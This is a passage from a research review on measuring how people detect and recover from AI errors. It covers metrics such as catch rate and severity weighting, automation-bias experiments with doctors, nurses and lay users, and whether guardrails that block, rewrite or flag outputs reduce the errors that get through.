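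Both measures from Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the user and the AI start with the same answer because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, testers cannot infer reliance from them. But these cases matter a lot for recovery. Suppose the allergic user first decides for herself whether each of 100 dishes contains nuts, then sees the planner's answer, which is wrong for 20 of them. She is right at first about 14 of those 20 and keeps her answer on 12. On the other 6, she makes the same mistake as the planner, perhaps because she doesn't know that frangipane contains almonds, and keeps her answer. Her catch rate is still 12 out of 20, or 60%, but her relative self-reliance is 12 out of 14, or 86%, because it leaves out six of the eight escapes.

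### Writing, coding and other tasks without a first answer

People who ask a chatbot for a recipe, a letter or a piece of code usually have no answer of their own yet, so they have nothing to change or keep when they see the AI's. Asking them to write one first would change the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that working through a problem alone can make people less likely to over-rely on the AI afterwards, but can also anchor them to their own answer. Their measures therefore apply to people who have already thought about the problem, while many chatbot users turn to the AI to avoid doing so. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 of the 22 studies it reviews used the two-step design. Only four showed the advice from the start, and some of those used both designs.

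Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the missing first answers from people who did the same task without AI. This works when a task has only a few possible answers, such as deciding whether a review is genuine or fake. It is of little use for a 500-word letter, which no two people would write the same way.

For long outputs, testers can score the parts instead. If a letter contains 5 planted errors and 45 correct statements, the catch rate is the share of errors the user removes or repairs, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct statements she deletes or makes wrong. Peh and colleagues score their checking tasks this way, and place true but surprising statements beside the errors so that reflexively suspicious users lose marks. Testers need a rule for harmless edits, since a user who rewrites a true sentence in her own style hasn't rejected it. They also need a separate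 count for omissions, which users can repair only by adding text.

### Reasonable decisions that turn out wrong

All these measures judge a decision by whether it turned out to be right. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu and colleagues object that people have to decide before they know the outcome. If an AI is usually right on a certain kind of case, following it is reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong. They propose comparing the user with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how often the AI and the user are each right on that kind of case.

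In an invented example, a user and an AI disagree about whether each of 100 photographs shows a tumour. The AI is right about 45 of the 50 sharp photographs but only 15 of the 50 blurred ones, so the user is right about the other 35 blurred ones. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on the sharp photographs and the user on the blurred ones, and get 80 right. Someone who always followed the AI would get 60 right.

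Suppose the user follows the AI on 30 sharp photographs and 10 blurred ones, chosen at random. On average she gets 60 right, no better than the AI alone. If she had followed it on 40 sharp photographs instead, she would have got 72 right. She loses 12 correct answers by following the AI on the wrong photographs, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. She loses another 8 by following it too rarely, which they call reliance loss.

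The two losses may need different remedies. Telling a user how accurate the AI is might be enough if she underestimates it, but it won't teach her which photographs to be wary of. The approach needs more data than a catch rate does, because testers must estimate how often the user and the AI are each right in every kind of case. It is also a useful check on seeded errors, because a user's failure to catch an error isn't evidence of carelessness if nothing she could see or look up pointed to it.

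### Repairs and time

Rejecting a bad output is only part of recovering from it. Suppose the allergic user rejects 12 of the 20 recipes with nuts and makes 9 of those 12 safe. In two others she takes out the almonds but leaves the marzipan, and she replaces the last with a recipe containing pistachios. Her catch rate is 60%, but she has fully repaired only 45% of the bad recipes. Testers should also check what she did with the 8 safe recipes she rejected, since any replacement could contain nuts.

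Time to recover runs from the moment the error appears until it can no longer do harm. Testers often report the average time, which covers only the errors that the user repaired. Someone who quickly fixes the easy errors and never finds the hard ones will therefore look faster than someone who spends ten minutes tracking down a hard one. The share of errors repaired before a deadline avoids this problem because it counts missed errors as failures. If the shop packs the order after ten minutes and the user has made 7 of the 20 recipes safe by then, her rate is 35%.

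Rewarding speed in itself would favor people who send the AI's output without reading it, because they always finish first. Peh and colleagues therefore record time but leave it out of the score.

### Weighting by severity

So far every escape has counted the same. Now suppose only 3 of the 20 bad recipes contain nuts and the other 17 have minor faults, such as a wrong portion size. The testers weight each minor fault at 1 and each recipe with nuts at 50. Two users each catch 12 of the 20 bad recipes and wrongly reject 8 safe ones.

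| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor faults caught, out of 17 | 12 | 9 |
| Recipes with nuts caught, out of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Weight of the escapes | 155 | 8 |
| Severity-weighted catch rate | 7% | 95% |

Both users have the same catch rate and accuracy, although User A would have eaten nuts three times. Adding easy cases hides the problem further. If both users also accept 900 more safe recipes, their accuracy rises to 98.4%, but User A has still missed all three recipes with nuts.

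The severity of mistakes can change which of two ways of working is better. Berger and colleagues used existing data to calculate what would happen if a person and an AI judged each case separately and a second person broke ties. Compared with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises one person, accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher when the AI was right and about 12 points lower when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the tie-break arrangement was more accurate overall. But if a mistake made when the AI is wrong did more than about three times as much harm as a mistake made when it is right, the usual arrangement would do less harm overall.

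The weights are value judgements, and it is hard to justify giving an allergic reaction a weight of 50 rather than 20 or 500. Any single index, including the combined risk score in NIST's pilot, depends on such choices. Testers can make their choices visible by reporting the catch rate for each level of severity and showing whether other plausible weights would change the ranking.

Peh and colleagues use ceilings instead of weights for the worst errors. In their test of how well people work with AI, a serious failure caps the result for the task, however good the rest of the work is. They cite medical licensing exams in which certain errors fail a candidate outright, and one medical school where many candidates with high marks had missed actions essential to patient safety. When they graded whole tests taken by simulated candidates, a single careless fault averaged out once each skill was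 tested with two tasks instead of one, but a leak of private information still failed the candidate because of the ceiling.

The definition of a serious failure is open to question because it requires that a competent person working without AI would almost never make the error. By that standard, a drug dosing error that good doctors occasionally make would not count as serious, even if it killed a patient.

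### Measuring whether a team is ready

Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, argues that testers should ask whether a human-AI team is ready for use, meaning that people can recognise failures, rely on the AI to the right degree and recover from errors. Lee proposes measuring this from logs of what people do, because trust questionnaires often predict reliance poorly. For each case, the log records the correct answer, the user's first answer, the AI's answer, the user's final answer and the timing of each step.

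One of the proposed measures, "reject-on-wrong", is another name for the catch rate for AI answers. "AI-harm" counts the cases in which a user was right before seeing the AI's answer and wrong afterwards. In the example with 100 dishes, it counts only 2 of the 8 escapes, so the designers can see that the other 6 came from mistakes the user shared with the planner. Other measures cover how often users undo decisions, how often they refer cases to someone else, and whether their skills last and carry over to new tasks.

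Several of the formulas would reward the wrong thing:

- The "reliance slope" is the rate at which users accept correct answers minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones, 90% − 40% = 50 points in the example. It is meant to show how well users distinguish the two, but it also depends on their threshold. If the user kept the same d′ and became much more reluctant to reject (a c of 1.5), her slope would fall to about 22 points.
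- The "calibration gap" averages the distance between a user's confidence and the result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has a gap of 0.42. If the same person always claimed to be certain, the gap would shrink to 0.30, so overconfidence would improve the score.
- "Retention" is the size of the change between sessions, in either direction. A user who improves would therefore look less stable than one who stays equally bad.

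The "near-miss rate" is the number of high-risk cases in which the AI is wrong but the final decision is right, divided by the total number of cases. It is hard to interpret because it falls both when the AI makes fewer errors and when users catch fewer of them. Testers would have to report it alongside the number of high-risk errors.

In everyday use, the correct answer may arrive late or never, so Lee suggests checking a sample of cases or using substitutes such as how often users disagree with the AI. Disagreement is a weak way to detect silent failures, because users don't disagree with errors they miss. Lee presents the measures as a starting point that still needs validation in each field, and reports no experiment with them.

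### Measuring what the person contributes

Peh and colleagues are trying to measure something narrower, the difference that a person makes to work done with AI. Their work-sample test gives candidates realistic tasks from a job and a live AI assistant to do them with. The difficulty is that the assistant may be able to do the whole task. They call the chance of passing by the best effortless method, such as pasting in the task and sending back the reply, the task's "AI floor". If g is the floor and F is the chance that a candidate can do the human part, then

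chance of passing = g + (1 − g) × F.

With a floor of 50%, a candidate who can do the human part only 20% of the time still passes 60% of the time. A test with this floor needs about three times as many tasks to measure people as precisely as a test with no floor.

When Peh and colleagues gave a current model a draft containing errors together with the source document, it corrected every error in all 15 runs across two tasks. A participant in a test with seeded errors could therefore get a perfect catch rate by pasting both documents into a chatbot, without reading either. If the test is meant to assess the safety of the human-AI team, this counts as a catch because the error is gone. But an employer using the test to choose between two candidates would learn almost nothing about them.

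Peh and colleagues test what the candidate understands by switching the AI off after she submits the work and asking her questions about it. An answer is correct if it describes the work accurately, even if the work is wrong. A candidate who can say that her menu includes marzipan has made a different mistake from one who doesn't know what is on it.

When Peh and colleagues checked their grading rules, 1 of 155 runs that simply copied the AI's output passed. Of ten tasks where plain copying had failed on the main part, only three also blocked every stronger shortcut they tried, such as pasting the task in pieces or relaying each new message to the AI. Their routine check uses five runs per task, but five straight failures show only that the shortcut's pass rate is below 45%. Showing that it is below 10% would take 29 straight failures. They also have to repeat the check whenever the model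 changes.

The evidence comes from one model and simulated candidates, and an AI assistant marked the copying runs. Peh and colleagues work for the institute that is developing the test as a commercial product, and they have not yet shown that its scores match how well people work with AI in their jobs.

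## How often do people catch AI errors?

In recent experiments, doctors rejected or corrected between about a fifth and three-quarters of the wrong advice an AI gave them. The share depended on who the doctors were, how the advice looked and how easily they could check it. Researchers know far less about how often members of the public catch errors when they ask a company's chatbot a question.

The problem first became clear in flight simulators. In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. People with the aid monitored the instruments less well, missing events that it failed to report. They also followed its wrong instructions when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Professional pilots made both errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's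 effects on clinical reasoning, notes that researchers later found the same bias in people using medical decision-support software. Most of the recent evidence also comes from medicine, where testers can compare each decision with a known diagnosis.

### Nurses with an early-warning tool

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) tested how people's judgement changes as an AI's predictions go from accurate to misleading. In its method, called Joint Activity Testing, people and an AI system work together on a range of difficult cases, some of which the AI handles well and some badly. The testers report the results for each level of AI performance instead of a single average.

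The participants were 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details. Depending on the condition, they saw nothing else, an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both.

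Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when given the most accurate predictions, and 96% to 120% worse when given the most misleading ones.

These percentages measure changes in the gap between participants' concern for emergency patients and their concern for the others. Suppose that without AI they rate emergencies at 7 on average and non-emergencies at 4, a gap of 3 points. Doing 60% better widens the gap to 4.8 points. Doing 100% worse closes it, so participants rate both groups the same on average. Doing 120% worse reverses it to −0.6, so participants are more concerned about non-emergency patients than emergency patients.

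The annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Adding them to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away".

Participants easily handled some cases on their own that the AI struggled with, but got them wrong when shown its misleading predictions. In their own article for AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), Morey and colleagues conclude that participants could not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. They think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient from the start, and do not blame laziness or a conscious decision to leave the job to the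 AI.

Morey and colleagues also warn that averages can hide rare but severe failures. Suppose an AI is as accurate as possible in nine cases out of ten and as misleading as possible in the tenth. At the midpoints of the paper's reported ranges, participants would do 60% better in the nine cases and 108% worse in the tenth, for an average improvement of 43%. A hospital that looked only at this average might buy the tool without realizing that its nurses would do much worse with one patient in ten.

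The experiment cannot show how often predictions that bad would occur on a ward, and with only ten cases, one or two unusual ones could have shaped the most extreme results. It also measured participants' concern rather than their actions. A nurse who rates a patient at 4 may still check on them an hour later, and colleagues or alarms on a ward might catch the mistake. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to say much about experienced staff. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the red bar, which the researchers designed for the experiment. A less prominent display might have had less influence.

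### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, found that doctors who had taken a course on AI could still be misled by its errors. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

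Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations that included errors. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, physicians got the three flawed cases right only about 62% of the time. The figure may have been lower among those who read the wrong advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians would have done better without advice.

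A similar trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, involved 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. It tested a way to help physicians spot errors, so both groups saw errors in three of the six cases. Without an error-free group, the trial cannot show how much the errors worsened physicians' performance.

Other researchers have used mistakes the AI made itself. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, and the others saw unedited output from GPT-4 in one of three formats. When GPT-4 offered a single wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation, the radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases. They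 did so in 30% of cases when GPT-4 explained its way to a wrong diagnosis step by step. But when GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and the first was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases.

GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in each format, which may explain some of why the ranked list looks far more dangerous. It was wrong on five of the 20 cases when it gave a single diagnosis, seven when it ranked five diagnoses, and four when it reasoned step by step. The radiologists also gave no answer before they saw the AI's, so some who agreed with a wrong diagnosis might have reached it alone.

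In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians, nearly all of them past their residency, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering alone, they saw an answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical texts and cites them, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%).

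Chanda and colleagues take this as a sign that physicians were discriminating and did not defer to CORA on everything. However, the 64.6% is a rate of relative self-reliance, so it leaves out the cases in which the physician and CORA were both wrong. Those cases can be worked out from the published counts. Physicians' first answers were wrong 215 times, and CORA was right in 171 of those cases and wrong in the other 44. Physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers, all in cases where CORA was right, so they corrected none of the 44. In total, CORA was wrong 92 times. Physicians on their own had been right in 48 of those cases (52%), and they finished with the right answer in 31 (34%).

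CORA still clearly helped overall, because it was right seven times out of eight. But on the questions it got wrong, physicians would have done better without seeing its answer.

### People who ask a chatbot

There is less evidence on the general public. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed chatbots offered by companies, hospitals and public bodies, and found few direct studies of how people deal with false answers in real use. Most of the experiments they discuss used related tasks, such as quizzes, product searches and questions to a general-purpose chatbot.

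An example illustrates their distinction between scepticism, checking and reliance. Suppose a passenger asks an airline's chatbot whether she can claim a refund after her trip, and it wrongly tells her that she can. She is sceptical if she thinks the answer may be wrong. She checks it if she looks up the airline's policy, and her check succeeds only if she finds the relevant rule and understands it. She relies on the answer if she books the flight because of it. She could be sceptical and still book because she is in a hurry. She could also refuse to book without having found any error, because she dislikes chatbots.

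Scepticism seems to be rare unless something prompts it. Blanchard and colleagues cite research on ordinary conversation in which people seldom considered whether a statement was true. People who do become more sceptical may still rely on false answers. Their review describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated false claims.

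An experiment by Liu and colleagues, also in the review, shows most clearly how people check AI answers. They planted plausible false information in a chatbot's answers while 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip, and they logged what each person did. People who relied heavily on false answers tended to skip reading the task properly, copy whole paragraphs and return to the chatbot repeatedly. Some hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway. People who relied less on false answers read the task carefully and moved through the material in smaller steps.

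The medical study of the general public mentioned earlier measured how well people and chatbots work together, not how often people catch AI errors. It had 1,298 participants and ten scenarios. People using an AI model identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, although the same models alone did so in 94.9%. This does not mean that people missed two-thirds of the AI's errors. The models made few errors when they had the full scenario, so most of the loss must have come from the conversation, for example because people left out symptoms or did not recognise the right suggestion when they saw it.

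People's own impressions don't help much either. In an experiment on choosing a car, participants found AI-based search more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led to less accurate decisions.

Outside the laboratory, people have missed AI errors they could have caught by checking. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. One public database had recorded 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026, although lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file. Neither example can be used to calculate a catch rate, because nobody knows how many false answers passengers and lawyers noticed and discarded.

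*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled result for lay people, although its participants looked at pictures and did not chat. The 623 participants, none with a medical background, each judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten images and wrong about two. Its help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Depending on how the AI presented its reasons, right advice raised accuracy by 8.6 to 13.4 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 14.6 to 21.1 points.

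The two largest changes occurred when a language model explained the prediction in words. If the gains and losses with that version stayed the same size, the AI would have to be right more than 61% of the time to do more good than harm. It was right 83% of the time, well above that threshold, but the average benefit doesn't help a patient whose melanoma it calls a mole.

### Experience, task and ease of checking

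Experienced people usually resist wrong advice better than beginners, but the size of their advantage varies widely. The figures below come from two experiments with medical images. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the first, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers simulated the AI, making its first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility and 12 of the other 40 wrong. In the second, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, and the AI sometimes marked one that was not there.

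| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable: no AI | Scans rated unremarkable: AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The false alarms did not change how often the most experienced readers called a brain scan unremarkable, but the most experienced mammogram readers were right less than half the time when given wrong suggestions. Each group in the brain-scan experiment made only 30 of these readings in each condition, so one or two unusually stubborn experts could explain the result. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable and that AI assistance could lead people to miss cancers.

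Xu and colleagues make a stronger claim for expertise. In a second experiment, they asked 153 primary care physicians to name the disease in photographs of skin, and wrong AI advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. But the task was so hard that their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A more useful result is that 320 medical students who did the same task followed the AI more than the physicians did.

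Xu and colleagues also report that the people who deferred most to the AI performed worst without it. Zewe repeats this finding in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, but it follows partly from how Xu and colleagues defined deference. They counted participants as deferential if they misjudged every case that the AI misjudged. Someone who ignored the AI but misjudged those cases on their own would also qualify, and weak diagnosticians are more likely to misjudge them.

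Experience also protects people less when they see the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which describes the version of the study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, reports that physicians too deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first.

Morey and colleagues argue that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. This can be true even if experts do better on average, because individuals within each group differ. An employer could reasonably expect a team of senior radiologists to catch more errors than a team of trainees, but could not assume that any particular senior radiologist would catch a given error.

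People may also be unable to tell afterwards whether an AI misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy didn't change, so they could apparently tell that it had changed their minds but not whether their answers had improved.

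How often people catch errors also depends on the task. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a much better result than in any of the diagnostic experiments. A transcript can be checked against what the doctor said, and a garbled drug name often looks wrong on the page, whereas a reader may have to solve the whole case to see that a plausible diagnosis is wrong. Even in notes, reviewers find omissions harder to spot than false statements, because nothing on the page draws attention to what is missing. Checking also takes time. In one simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

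*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users become more likely to follow an AI as its output becomes harder to confirm independently. Visible sources do not always solve this problem. Physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues sometimes used one as a reason to abandon a right answer. They rated whether each cited text supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own. When CORA was wrong and they saw no support for its answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one text supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

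A text can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues suspect that physicians did not reliably notice the difference. Physicians also saw CORA's answer before they rated the texts, so those who already found it convincing may have been readier to see support for it. The study did not assign good and bad citations at random, and the numbers are small. Still, even with the evidence on the screen and a requirement to rate every text, these physicians switched to the wrong answer in 15 of 23 cases.

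### Older models and rarer errors

Nearly all of these results come from models that others have since surpassed, and even ChatGPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest. Spitzer and colleagues used GPT-4, and Xu and colleagues generated their explanations with GPT-4V, its image-reading version. The trial in Pakistan used ChatGPT-4o, while the medical study of the general public used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Chanda and colleagues chose Llama-4 Scout because a clinic could run it on its own computers.

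How far a study's results go out of date as AI improves depends on where the errors came from. Dratsch and colleagues used no real AI in their experiment, so better models would not make its results out of date. The results describe how radiologists respond to a wrong suggestion that they believe came from a computer. Spitzer and colleagues measured responses to the mistakes that GPT-4 happened to make on 20 cases, and a stronger model would make fewer and different mistakes.

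Participants also saw errors far more often than they would with a good current system. Errors appeared in half of the recommendations in the flawed set in Pakistan, 12 of the last 40 mammogram suggestions, two of the 12 mole predictions and about one in eight of CORA's answers. The catch rates may therefore be higher than they would be in everyday use, though probably by less for the physicians who used CORA, because nobody told them which of its answers were wrong.

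People will probably catch a smaller share of errors as AI models improve. They tend to miss rare things and, as the model by Holstein and colleagues implies, have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right. Also, as the AI comes to know more than its users, more of its remaining mistakes will be ones that the users would have made too. The physicians who used CORA recovered from none of the 44 mistakes of this kind.

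Fluent writing may add to the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that confident language makes automation bias more likely, but reports that none of the studies it found had tested this directly. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence for this concern. In their study, wrong advice lowered lay people's accuracy significantly more when a language model explained it than when the AI gave only its prediction and confidence.

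The share of errors that users catch can fall even when users are as careful as before and fewer errors get past them. Suppose an old model makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers, of which 70 are obvious and 30 subtle. Users catch 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, so they catch 72 and miss 28. A new model makes only 10 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones in the same number of answers. If users are just as careful, they catch 15 of the 30. Their catch rate has dropped from 72% to 50%, but the number of errors they miss has also dropped, from 28 to 15. Even if they stopped checking, 30 errors would get through, only two more than with the old model. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the subtle errors do.

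## What changes when automated guardrails are switched on?

A guardrail reduces the number of unacceptable outputs that reach the user, but the user may then catch a smaller share of those that get through. The human-AI team is safer only if fewer unacceptable outputs go uncaught overall, so testers need to run the same task with the guardrail on and off. Such experiments are scarce, and a limited search found none that did this with a chatbot and counted the errors its users caught. The closest evidence comes from tools that check prescriptions, mammograms and circuit boards.

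### Blocking, rewriting and flagging

A blocking guardrail withholds an output. If it blocks the macaron recipe, the woman with the nut allergy sees either a refusal or another recipe that the planner generated instead.

A rewriting guardrail changes the output before the user sees it. For example, it might replace almond flour with ground sunflower seeds in a recipe that should be nut-free, and the user sees what looks like an ordinary recipe. If the guardrail corrects the ingredient list but leaves "sprinkle with flaked almonds" in the last step, the error may be harder to spot than before, because the list the user checks looks safe. Testers should count a rewrite as a success only if the finished recipe is acceptable.

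A flagging guardrail leaves the recipe as it is and adds a warning, such as a red label next to the almond flour. She still has to judge whether each warning is right and how much to relax when there isn't one.

### When a guardrail reduces escapes

Let g be the share of bad outputs that a guardrail blocks. Let m0 be the share of bad outputs that the user misses when the guardrail is off, and m1 the share she misses, among those that still reach her, when it is on. Out of N bad outputs, N × m0 escape without the guardrail. With it, N × (1 − g) reach the user and she misses N × (1 − g) × m1 of them. Escapes fall only if

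(1 − g) × m1 < m0.

In the earlier example, 20 of 100 recipes contained nuts and the user missed 8 of them, so her miss rate without the guardrail (m0) is 40%. Suppose her catch rate drops from 60% to 20% when the guardrail is on. Her miss rate with the guardrail (m1) is then 80%.

| Guardrail | Bad recipes blocked | Bad recipes that reach her | Her catch rate | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 20 | 60% | 8 |
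| On, blocks half | 10 | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| On, blocks three-quarters | 15 | 5 | 20% | 4 |

The guardrail breaks even when g equals 1 − m0/m1, which is 50% here. If she stopped checking altogether, m1 would be 100% and the break-even point would rise to 60%, the same as her catch rate without a guardrail. A guardrail that blocks a larger share of errors than she would catch alone therefore reduces escapes even if she stops checking. If all errors are equally serious, only a weaker guardrail can leave her worse off.

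As with improved models, her catch rate can also fall without any loss of vigilance. Suppose the ten recipes that the guardrail blocks all include the word "almonds", and she would have caught every one herself. Of the remaining ten, she catches 2 and misses 8. Her catch rate is now 20%, although she is checking as carefully as ever, and 8 recipes still escape because the guardrail only duplicated her work. If its mistakes had been unrelated to hers, she would have caught 6 of the remaining ten and only 4 would have escaped. Testers can tell duplication from complacency by using the method described earlier, with planted errors that the guardrail is certain to miss.

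What users know about the guardrail also affects how alert they are. Users who have never heard of it may still become less alert because bad recipes have become rare, and users who believe it is running may relax even when it is off. A fuller test would therefore have four groups, covering each combination of guardrail on or off and users told or not told that it is running.

### Prescribing with and without alerts

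Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, came close to an on/off test of a guardrail that flags errors, although those errors did not come from an AI. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictitious patients from lists of requested medicines. Each list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. Students could look up any drug in a built-in reference.

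For three patients the software gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For another three it flagged the dangerous medicine. For the last three it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead. The instructions described the alerts as highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and told students always to check the reference.

Without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of cases. They missed it in 8.3% of cases when the software flagged it, and in 77.8% when the software flagged the wrong one. Interruptions and longer lists made no significant difference.

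The formula needs a small change for flagging, because flagged errors still reach the user. If the software flags a share f of the errors, the overall miss rate is

f × 8.3% + (1 − f) × 77.8%.

This is lower than 49.1% only if f is above about 41%. The threshold is rough because it assumes that the two miss rates do not change with f. The alerts failed for half of the patients for whom they were switched on. If the tool had rarely failed, students might have trusted it more and missed even more of the errors it left unflagged.

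The false alert may also have distracted students from the dangerous medicine, so the missing alert may not explain the whole increase. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested wrong marks and missing marks separately. Nineteen students searched mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer. A detection tool drew a red box around 60 of every 100 cancers, drew it in the wrong place for 20 and drew nothing for the other 20. Students missed cancers most often when there was no box. They also needed more evidence to report a cancer on an unmarked image, although they knew the tool sometimes left cancers unmarked.

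Their caution was partly reasonable. The tool marked 80% of the images that contained a cancer and 25% of those that didn't, so 20 of every 695 unmarked images (2.9%) contained one, compared with 10% of all images. A user therefore has good reason to be less suspicious when nothing is flagged. But it would be a mistake to treat 2.9% as zero, or to forget that missing a cancer is far worse than raising a false alarm.

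### When bad outputs become rare

By making bad outputs rarer, a guardrail can lower the share that people catch, even if they don't know about it, because people tend to miss rare things. Kunar describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in a hundredth.

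Experts doing their normal jobs also seem to miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with the added cases, only about 1% of the mammograms in that work showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists. The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so rarity was not the only difference, but one would expect them to try harder in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

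These increases are too small to cancel out the benefit of a good guardrail. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad and users miss 16 of them, in line with the laboratory results. To cut the share of bad outputs to 1%, a guardrail would have to block 91 of the 100, leaving 9. If users missed 30% of those, about 3 would get through. Even if users missed all 9, that would be fewer than the 16 they missed without the guardrail.

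Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help with the errors that remain. In the blood-cell experiment described earlier, students missed just over half of the cancerous cells when these were rare. Epping and colleagues found that majority votes by seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies the answer most people give. Letting any one reviewer stop an output would avoid this but raise more false alarms.

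*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. In the study, 226 people sorted 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". They classified 62% of the smooth galaxies correctly when 90% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when only 10% were. People did worse on the common type, including when most of the galaxies were non-smooth.

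Unlike in the blood-cell experiment, nobody told these participants what mix to expect. They had seen six examples of each type beforehand and received no feedback. After a long run of identical answers, people in the lopsided groups were more likely to switch to a wrong one, perhaps because they felt the other type was due. Pesenti and colleagues call this explanation exploratory. If it is right, a user who doesn't know how few errors get past her guardrail might start rejecting good recipes after a long run of them.

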